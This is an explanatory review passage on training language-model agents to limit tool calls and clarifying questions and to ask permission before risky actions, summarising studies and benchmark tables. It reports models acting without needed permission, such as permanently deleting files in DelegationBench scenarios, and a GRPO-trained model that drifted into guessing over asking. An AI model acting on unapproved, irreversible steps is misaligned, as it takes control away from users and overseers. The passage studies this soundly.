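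The studies also tested models on tasks similar to those they trained on. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, and Chen and colleagues on mathematics and factual questions. Fang and Sun tried AdaTIR with a search tool, but they trained a separate model for it. That model made 0.95 searches per question compared with 1.00, and got 31.3% right compared with 30.0%, so the method hardly reduced searching. None of the five penalty studies trained a model to make fewer calls to one tool and then checked whether it still used a different tool when it needed to.

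Even a small change from the training tasks could lower accuracy. Ye and colleagues tested their models on four collections of factual questions, most of which required linking only two facts. The training data included different questions from three of these collections. The 4B and 27B models kept their accuracy, but the 9B model, which had cut its calls the most, did worse on all four collections. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high tag. Shorter tasks have fewer wasted calls to remove, so a model that has learned to halve its calls on long research tasks may skip calls it needs on shorter ones.

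## Training models to ask fewer and better clarifying questions

A query penalty discourages a model from asking questions but doesn't teach it which ones are worth asking. The outcome of the task could in principle teach this, since a good question should make success more likely, but learning from outcomes takes a lot of computation when tasks are long. To score one set of questions about a software repair, a trainer would have to run a coding agent for up to 30 steps, and if the repair failed, the trainer still wouldn't know which question was at fault. Many trainers therefore score the questions directly, and the results depend on the scoring criteria.

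### Which missing details matter

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing details make software repairs fail. They used 500 real problem reports ("issues") from SWE-Bench Verified. From experts' notes on 112 vague issues, they drew up six categories of information: the error itself, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, how to reproduce the problem, the software versions, and outside references. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues three times, leaving out different categories. A coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions and repaired 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

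They used Shapley values to divide this loss among the categories. A category's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the predicted chance of success, averaged over every possible order of adding the categories. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with no details, 35% with the error message, 25% with the software version and 50% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The version adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the whole gain of 30 points.

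The weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.34 for the error, 0.18 for implementation, 0.16 for versions, 0.14 for reproducing the problem, 0.11 for expected behaviour and 0.07 for outside references. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The weights reflect the size of each category's effect but not its direction, so a detail that misled the agent would also count as important.

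Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that people most often leave out details that matter only moderately, but their figures conflict. They report in the text that 65% of the vague issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but they reverse the two figures in their list of categories. If the list is right, people most often leave out error information, which is the detail that matters most.

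### Four scores for a set of questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write all its questions at once, before a separate agent starts the repair. The reward is the average of four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer, and $r_{\text{varied}}$ is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or the model's questions about other issues. The third score, $r_{\text{answerable}}$, is the share whose answers appear in the complete issue. Users can usually copy an error message, for instance, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run. The last score is the average weight of the categories the questions ask about. A set earns nothing if more than half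 its questions are redundant or more than half are generic.

This reward contains no query penalty, but it can favour smaller sets of questions because all four scores are averages. One answerable question about the error gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34)/4 = 0.835. Adding an equally answerable question about implementation lowers the reward to about 0.816, even if the extra answer would help the repair. In practice, the number of questions rose from 1.5 per issue after initial training on examples to 3.0 after reinforcement learning. This may be because a single question gets no reward if it is redundant, whereas a set of three with one redundant question can still get most of the reward.

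The relevance score depends only on a question's category, so it doesn't measure whether a particular answer would change a particular repair. In the route-planning tasks, such a score would be the same for a deadline that changes the plan and a matched deadline that doesn't.

### Three questions instead of five

The test used 250 incomplete issues, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the complete version.

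| Who asked the questions | Issues repaired | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The agent made about as many repairs with the trained model's questions (92) as with GPT-5's (89), but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. Removing the details had reduced the agent's repairs by 48, and the trained model's questions recovered 36 of those. GPT-5 is several generations old, so newer models may ask better questions without this training.

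The trained model apparently did as well with fewer answers because the information it asked for was more useful. It asked about the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. When one user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, what kind of spaces appeared in an intermediate typesetting file, which few users would know. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the trained model's questions were about something that was already in the issue or that the user couldn't supply.

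The repair rate was 32.0% without the relevance score in training and 24.4% without the answerability score, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. This explanation seems doubtful because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano, with the same share, asked questions that raised the repair rate by seven points. The version without the answerability score may have had an unlucky training run.

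As in *ClarEval*, every request in the test was incomplete, so the study can't show whether the trained model would avoid asking questions about a complete one. In one hopeful example, the model asked nothing about an issue on which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. But the reward gives little guidance on when to ask nothing, since its formulas divide by the number of questions and so assign no score when there are none. Answering also took the simulated user no time or effort, and the agent had only one round of questions. A stronger coding agent might reproduce the error by itself, which would make questions in the most heavily weighted category much less useful.

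### Rewarding information

Other trainers measure how much each reply tells a model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to question customers on behalf of a customer-service agent. During training they have a written statement of what the customer really wants, $G^*$. The reward is the rise in the likelihood that the model gives to this statement:

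$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the reply and $L$ the length of the statement in tokens. If the typical probability of each token rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the reward is log(0.60/0.50), or about 0.18. Staying silent earns zero, and an exchange that distracts the model earns less than zero, so the model has a reason not to ask when it already knows enough. The simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because a more forthcoming one would let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

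After this training, the number of questions fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks and from 13.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, which were not part of the training. With 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each gain is about two tasks per run. Better questions had little room to raise success, because missing information explained few of the failures. Even when the agent received the customer's full wishes at the start, it succeeded on only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks. The drop in questions without any loss of success is more convincing than the gains in success.

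The same questioner helped some stronger agents more. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, success on airline tasks rose from 30% to 42%. An untrained questioner raised it to 40%, but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the likelihood after the reply, without subtracting the likelihood before it. Average success was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% with the subtraction. In theory the subtraction should hardly matter, because the earlier likelihood is the same for every candidate question in a group and cancels out when training compares them. Unless the two versions scored silence differently, the gap suggests that results from these small tests vary a lot by chance.

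In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues score the likelihood of the right answer instead of the user's goal. Their method is called CIGAsk. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table covers two years. The model asks which year, and the user replies that it is 2019. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, then estimates the probability of the right answer $y^*$ with the reply and with the reply deleted:

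$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{no reply}).$$

If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is 0.69. The model's reward is 0.3 times this gain, before the training method rescales it. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, as Deng and colleagues do, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the frozen copy scored the questions.

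Information gain can't reward a question that the model never asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus that depends on whether each training request is labeled "ambiguous". The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear request. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly, which is why Li and colleagues call the bonus asymmetric. The table shows what each part contributed on questions about financial tables. The last column measures the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones, from 0 to 1.

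| Added to the reward for a right answer | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

The bonus had the largest effect in getting the model to ask clarifying questions. Adding information gain to the bonus improved the answers, but it also raised the share of clear requests that the model asked about from 16.7% to 26.0%. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of the model's questions would be about clear ones. The model asked less often, 6% and 9% of the time, on two collections of general-knowledge questions that were new to it. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

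### Information that does not improve the choice

As with the ET scan, an informative answer need not improve the choice. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel room for a guest who is equally likely to prefer a high floor or a low one, and has a 10% chance of needing step-free access. Asking about the floor removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking about access removes only 0.47 bits. But suppose the wrong floor is a loss of 0.02 to the guest, and a room they can't get into is a loss of 1. An assistant that doesn't ask gets the floor wrong half the time and the access wrong a tenth of the time, so the floor question prevents an expected loss of 0.01 and the access question prevents one of 0.10. A reward for information alone would still favour the floor question.

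*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses an example of this form to prove that the most informative question can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. If the guest doesn't care about the floor at all, a useless question gets the highest reward.

Deng and colleagues' reward can encourage needless questions because it counts every detail in the statement of the customer's goal, whether or not the detail affects what the agent does. If the statement mentioned why a customer was returning a lamp, asking for the reason would earn a reward even if it made no difference to the refund. *CLAIM* (2026) selects training questions by how much a simulated reply reduces the disagreement among several models' answers. A question would get the highest score if the reply led all the models to the same answer, even a wrong one.

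CIGAsk comes closer to valuing a question by its effect on the model's choice, because it rewards a reply only if the reply makes the right answer more likely. It can still reward a reply that raises the probability of that answer from 0.90 to 0.99, although the model would probably have given it anyway. The deduction for asking about clear requests works against this, but it requires labelled requests. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a reply by how much it changes what the agent is likely to do next, which is close to testing whether a query is useless. Since a changed action isn't always a better one, *InfoPO* combines this reward with one for completing the task.

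A reward for well-written questions reflects the value of an answer even less directly. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had another model judge whether each question was relevant, clear and specific. Success on simulated bookings rose from 26% to 46%, and conversations became shorter. But the model also earned points for including a question in the right format, and was not penalised for unnecessary ones. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage long or repetitive questioning in other settings. *IntentRL* (2026) deducts points for questions that are repeated or merely restate the request, but it might not penalise a new question about an irrelevant detail.

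A trainer can avoid the problem by rewarding only the result and subtracting a penalty for each question, because a useless question then always lowers the reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) and *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both do this. However, an experiment with household robots shows that such a reward is harder to learn from.

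### How many questions to allow

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to carry out requests such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in homes with several cups. The robot can explore and ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. When it was rewarded only for success, with a small penalty for time, it asked no questions and never succeeded. The task was probably too long for the robot to succeed by chance, so it had no successes to learn from.

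The full reward also gave points for intermediate steps and for questions that helped identify the object, and deducted points for each question beyond a budget. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate versions with budgets equal to the minimum number of questions needed for the task, or one, two or four more. Success rose with the budget, but so did the number of questions relative to the minimum.

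Even with the tightest budget, the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in unfamiliar homes and succeeded 90% of the time. A version trained only to imitate examples asked 1.5 times as many as necessary and succeeded 48% of the time. On tasks that needed more questions than those in training, the imitation-trained version asked fewer than the minimum and succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 65% for the version trained with rewards.

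*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) fixes the number of questions during training, so the model can increase its reward only by asking better ones. Because the number is fixed, this training can't teach the model when to stop asking.

### A model that stopped asking its second question

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a simpler task, in which a customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?" and the assistant must identify the item. It sees a list of candidates and may ask up to three questions about features such as brand or position. It scores 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question it asks.

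The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question in 52% of the episodes that needed none and in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.49, less than the 0.58 it would have earned by never asking. Training it to imitate a program that always picks the most discriminating question raised the reward to 0.938. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then continued training the model with GRPO in five separate runs.

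In one of these runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after one question on 84% of the episodes that required more. Its average reward fell only to 0.881, because such episodes make up 9% of the test. From the average reward and the number of questions alone, a reader could have mistaken this for a slightly less accurate but more efficient model.

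The model asked too few questions to maximise its own reward, even allowing for the 0.1 penalty for asking. If two jackets remain, a guess is right half the time and gives an average reward of 0. A question that tells them apart makes a right answer certain, so asking gives a reward of 0.9 after the penalty.

Lucky guesses may be part of the explanation. A correct guess after one question earns 0.9, while asking twice and answering correctly earns 0.8. GRPO compared only four attempts at each episode. If two of them guess and both happen to be right, training favours guessing, and group normalisation can make the 0.1 difference count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Wrong guesses should outweigh lucky ones over many episodes, but few training episodes needed a second question.

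Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged. That model drafts a question and an answer, and BACE trains only a small chooser that decides which to use. The average reward was about 0.940 in all five runs. The chooser almost always followed the simple rule of asking as long as more than one candidate remained. On episodes that needed two questions, BACE asked exactly two and answered correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for GRPO. However, the chooser receives the list of remaining candidates, which contains only one item in clear episodes, so it never has to detect ambiguity from the request itself.

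### An adjustable price

One fixed price can't suit every user, so Berant and colleagues put the price in the prompt and trained a single model, Gemma 2 9B, to respond to it. The model can answer directly, answer for several possible meanings at once, or first ask one question. Its reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w,$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ is the number of words in the answer. The prompt states $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha$ = 20, a question has to raise accuracy by more than 20 points to be worth asking, if the answer is equally long either way.

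The training method also guards against lucky guesses. For each request and each pair of penalties, it samples many conversations and averages each strategy's reward over all the meanings the request could have. It then trains the model on conversations that use the strategy with the highest average. A guess that suits only one meaning may earn a high reward in one conversation, but it does badly on average.

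On general-knowledge questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties in its prompt but no such training, asked more as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less, from 34% to 22%.

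A clarifying question helps little if the assistant can't use the reply. When Berant and colleagues made the untrained Gemma model ask a clarifying question before every answer, its accuracy on ambiguous general-knowledge questions rose only from 14 to 16 points, probably because it often didn't know the answer to either version of the question. When it had a financial document to consult, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 52 to 63. On clear questions about the same documents, having to ask lowered its accuracy from 72 to 69.

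The trained model was better at asking less often than at choosing which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at requests where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best strategy. The model made the right change in 45% of these cases on general knowledge and 62% on financial documents.

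## Giving the agent the price and the probabilities

Some researchers compute the probabilities an agent needs, or give it those probabilities, when it has to decide, instead of training it to judge which questions are worth asking.

### Scoring each question before asking it

Dong and colleagues turn the value-of-information formula into a procedure that an ordinary language model can carry out. The procedure starts from a list of things the user might have in mind, such as the 100 possible animals in a guessing game, and the model gives each a probability. The model then drafts a few questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply if each item on the list were the right one, and re-estimates the probabilities given each possible reply. A program puts these figures into the formula, and the agent asks the best question only if it is worth more than its price.

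Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four settings: the animal game, choosing among 15 diagnoses, predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopping online from a request with details removed. The comparison agents asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, judged for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. On flights, GPT-4.1 did as well with 1.5 questions per task as with a fixed four. In shopping, the calculation didn't help when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. Agents using it scored 0.52, while those that never asked scored 0.54.

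The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score on animals and diagnoses.

| Price per question | Best comparison agent | Agent that calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report a gain of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but they measured that gain with the price set at 0.05. At the two highest prices their method lost, and at 0.20 the agent would have done better never to ask. Even the gain at 0.05 is uncertain, because their more detailed results for the same model and price show a difference of only 0.26, with the method scoring 4.05 and the agent that judges for itself scoring 3.79. These totals are consistent with counting ten animal games for every diagnosis. If so, the agent using their method averaged −0.06 per animal game, less than it would have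 earned by guessing at once, and its whole lead came from the diagnoses.

The animal game also shows the drawback of looking only one question ahead. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1% of the time. A yes-or-no answer can at most double that, so the first question is worth at most 0.01, and such an agent, even with correct probabilities, would not ask it at a price of 0.05. Yet seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal for a total of 0.35. The agent in the tests asked anyway because it overestimated what it would learn. In one game that Dong and colleagues print, it valued its first question at 0.26. Such overestimates make up for looking only one question ahead when the price is low, but they probably explain much of the loss when it is high.

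### Boxes with known probabilities

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, removed the guesswork by giving the agent the true probabilities. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or first check whether a box holds the prize. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a stated factor $\gamma$. If the likeliest box has probability $q$, then

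$$V_{\text{guess}} = q, \qquad V_{\text{check}} = \gamma\,\big[q + (1-q)\,V_{\text{rest}}\big],$$

where $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the value of playing on with the other boxes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, guessing is worth 0.68 and checking only 0.19. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, checking is worth 0.87, so the agent should check.

Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 100 such games, always stating $\gamma$.

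| What the model had | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor reasoning | 11% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.48 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.44 |
| Both | 94% | 0.63 |
| The best policy itself | 100% | 0.65 |

The best policy depends on the probabilities, so the low scores without them don't indicate bad judgement. Comparing the two versions that had the probabilities is more informative. In the example with $\gamma$ at 0.2, the model without reasoning checked the least likely box, then the most likely, and then guessed the third, when a correct guess was worth only 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated both values and guessed immediately.

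This game comes close to testing whether a model seeks information for its own sake. When given the odds and the price and allowed to calculate, this small model mostly declined checks that weren't worth the price. But every check could still have changed its guess, so the game doesn't test whether the model would make queries that couldn't.

### Training with a price but no probabilities

Ding and colleagues also built a task in which an agent could learn the probabilities from experience. The agent has to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, or whether to skip the first row. It can run a reliable test for any of these details, or run code on its best guess. Each test and each code run multiplies the final reward by a stated factor. The file names contain hints, such as "eu", which makes semicolons likely.

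Suppose each test and each run multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the agent's best guess about each of three details is right two times in three. Testing all three details and then running the code earns 0.66. Running the code first, and testing only if it fails, earns 0.68 on average, because all three guesses are right 30% of the time. But if a run reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first earns 0.48 and running first only 0.42. The agent should therefore consider how much a run reduces the reward when deciding whether to test first.

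Reinforcement learning didn't teach Qwen3-8B to adjust to the prices of tests and runs, although they were in both its instructions and its reward. The trained model always tested something before running any code, whether a run cost half as much as a test or four times as much. Ding and colleagues then trained another version, which did adjust to the price. Its prompt included the probability of each format, which a tiny separate model had estimated from the file names.

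The rigid routine lowered the reward only slightly, though. The model trained on prices alone earned an average of 0.259, compared with 0.268 for the one that also had probabilities. The difference was significant when a run cost no more than a test. It disappeared when a run cost more, which is when testing first is usually right anyway.

So a model trained on costs alone may learn one routine that does fairly well on average, instead of learning to weigh the cost in each case. Query penalties may have the same problem, because they also leave the model to learn what each query is worth. This doesn't prove that such training must fail, since Ding and colleagues tried one small model on this task, and the model that Berant and colleagues trained asked less when the stated price rose.

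Inaccurate probabilities can leave an agent with a lower reward than no probabilities. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the model without probabilities earned a reward of 0.259. The agent given probabilities earned 0.251 when 40% of the predictions were scrambled, and 0.203 when the probabilities put 95% on a wrong format. Ding and colleagues describe their method as robust to moderate errors, but on these figures a moderately wrong estimate removes the benefit.

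A model's own estimates can be very wrong. On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its success rate by about 62 percentage points on average. It answered only 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so most of the error must have been overconfidence. In mathematics, Zeng and colleagues suspect the opposite problem, underconfidence. Ding and colleagues corrected the estimates using other questions with known answers, which cut the error to 3 points. With the corrected estimates, the model's average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, which could be chance. It searched 65% of the time, up from 61%, so any gain came from searching on the right questions.

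### Reading the need for a tool from the hidden states

A model's hidden states may be a better source of probabilities than its statements about itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests this with a benchmark called When2Tool. Its 18 kinds of task involve calculating, recalling facts, or following a procedure such as a short program, and each kind has three levels of difficulty. Without tools, six models averaged 69% correct on the easy tasks, 54% on the medium ones and 16% on the hard ones. Some hard tasks are about invented places and events, so no model could have learned the answers.

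The Probe&Prefill method uses the classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether it would fail without the tool. If the predicted chance of failure is below a threshold, the program starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. Training the classifier on 900 examples takes seconds, and running it adds less than a millisecond per task.

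The table compares the results of this method with those of written instructions, averaged over the six models. The changes are relative to a prompt that offers tools with no guidance on when to use them.

| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Only if necessary", after reasoning about the need | −0.82 | −15.8 |
| Tools described as expensive | −0.46 | −8.4 |
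| Tools forbidden | −0.71 | −28.7 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 |

Probe&Prefill cut calls by 38%, about as much as the warning about expense did, and lost a fifth as much accuracy. Qwen3-14B gives a fairer comparison with reasoning than the averages do, because the averages include the two Llama models that stopped producing valid calls when they had to reason first. Qwen3-14B got 92.0% of the tasks right with 1,589 calls when it reasoned about whether it needed a tool, and 94.1% with 1,509 calls when it used Probe&Prefill. The classifier also beat asking Qwen3-4B whether it could do without a tool, by 90.4% to 87.1% at the same rate of calling.

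Results varied a lot between models. Llama-3.3-70B made a third fewer calls, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. The plain warning about expense worked better for that model, cutting calls by 23% while accuracy rose to 81.4%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of the right choice did not have the same effect. The model became slightly more accurate but still made about one tool call per task, even after 6,000 examples. Each example contained a whole solution, so the decision whether to call a tool was only a small part of what the model was trained to copy.

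The classifier estimates whether a call is needed, which is only part of the call's value. Someone still has to choose the threshold for making a call, and the right threshold depends on the price. If the tool always turned a wrong answer into a right one, a call would be worth making whenever the chance of failure exceeded the price divided by the value of a right answer. The main results use a threshold of 0.5, which would suit a call that costs half as much as a right answer is worth, but few calls cost that much.

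It is also unclear how much the classifier detects beyond obvious difficulty. A version that learned only to separate easy tasks from hard ones got 82.2% of tasks right, compared with 84.8% for the original at about the same number of calls. The signal is weaker on less tidy data. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), similar classifiers were right about whether a step needed a tool 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, and missed about a quarter of the steps that needed one. When the When2Tool researchers moved to ordinary factual questions, they trained a new classifier for each collection. Searches fell by half or more on three of the six collections, with slightly better accuracy. The researchers used the test questions to pick the best threshold for each collection, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

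### Asking now or being corrected later

An agent that acts without asking may still learn what the user wanted, because the user can object. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), accounts for this by comparing a plan to ask a question before acting with a plan to act first and act again if the user corrects the agent. For ambiguous factual questions, the model lists five things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates what a user who meant it would say under each plan. The method assumes that a correction is more likely when the model is less sure. If the meaning with the most weight has a weight of 0.4, the assumed chance of a correction is 60%.

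REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its first answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and a medium limit on message length, it asked 4.0 questions per conversation when that answer was final. When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked 1.7 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. Without the calculation, the same model asked more questions when it could be corrected, 4.5 instead of 3.8, and also received 0.6 corrections. A version of REVOIR that valued information instead of better answers asked 5.3 questions when its answer was final, but did no better.

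With this small model, REVOIR interrupted less often than the plain agent, and its answers were about as good. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, its answers were better too. Without the calculation, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason at length, much as reasoning made models answer too early in the medical cases.

REVOIR did best in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59% of this person's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

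All these tests used simulated users. Nine people reviewed a sample of the conversations about factual questions and agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might correct the agent less often. Relying on corrections also makes sense only if a mistake is easy to undo. A user can reject a wrong answer and get another, but can't always recover a deleted file.

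### Missing options and the price of attention

These calculations cover only the possibilities on the list. If an assistant considers only morning and afternoon flights, it can be nearly certain of the morning flight and calculate that no question is worth asking, even though the traveller wants to go by train. REVOIR can add new meanings as a conversation goes on, but the same kind of omission may keep it from asking the first question.

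The list of actions can be incomplete too. Covering two or three meanings in one reply can be better than guessing or asking. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named the actors from several versions of the film. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, once the model had some room to reason, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. However, their grading didn't penalise long answers, and the extra names would annoy some users.

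None of these studies measured the price of a person's attention. Dong and colleagues set the same price for every question, though a tenth interruption is surely more annoying than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Their formula sets no price on messages within those limits, even if a short question interrupts someone at a bad moment. Errors in the price can easily reverse the decision. The assistant that was right to question the traveller at a price of 0.05 per interruption should book without asking at 0.15.

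Deciding also takes computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for the plain agent. The smallest increase, 8,000 tokens, could cost nearly as much as a web search at the prices Xie and colleagues quote. That is a small expense if it spares a person an unnecessary question, but spending that much to decide whether to run a single search makes little sense.

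## Asking permission before a risky action

Suppose an agent tidying a user's files is about to permanently delete an old folder. There is a 2% chance that the user would object, in which case deleting the folder would be a loss of 100. Interrupting the user to ask is a loss of 1. If the agent deletes the folder without asking, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Asking, and keeping the folder if the user says no, avoids that expected loss. Since 2 is more than the loss of 1 from interrupting, the agent should ask.

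Over 100 such folders, the agent will ask 100 times, losing 1 each time, and avoid about two losses of 100 each. The other 98 answers will be "yes". As with the traveller's flights, those 98 requests are needless only in hindsight. An agent that stopped asking because of them would save 100 but lose about 200.

Permission also gives the agent authority, which the calculation leaves out. If you are certain your neighbour would lend you his ladder, asking him has no value of information, but you still need his "yes" before you may take it. We could include authority in the calculation by counting any unauthorised action as a loss, but then not all of the request's value would come from information. Asking again for permission the user has already given adds no authority, so a user who has just said "delete the drafts folder" may reasonably find the question annoying.

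### Ten models and three students

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models can tell when they need permission. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many earlier tests merged the two kinds of asking, although they need different answers. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf needs to know which one the user means, while an agent about to delete a file permanently may know every fact and still need approval.

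The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the user can undo it, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." In one version, the agent proposes to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes to delete the image permanently.

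Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority would act in 69 of these, ask permission in 71, ask for a fact in 8 and refuse in 1. Their labels are a weak standard, because each student agreed with the other two only 74 to 80% of the time.

The first two columns of the table compare ten models with the students' majority. The last two show how often each model asked permission on 48 of the scenarios, first when judging a proposed action and then when doing the task itself.

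| Model | Acted when the students would not | Did not act when the students would | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% | 48% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25% | 24% | 40% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 39% | 27% | 23% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42% | 22% | 25% | 15% |
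| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55% | 24% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 26% | 10% | 0.4% |

Judged by the students' standard, nine of the ten models erred more often by asking too little than by asking too much. Some of the caution that looked excessive may also have been right. When the user hadn't requested the action, every model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. In one such scenario, the user asks only for a report on calendar conflicts, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. A majority of the students would still have acted in 8 of these 12 scenarios, but many users would probably want to be asked first.

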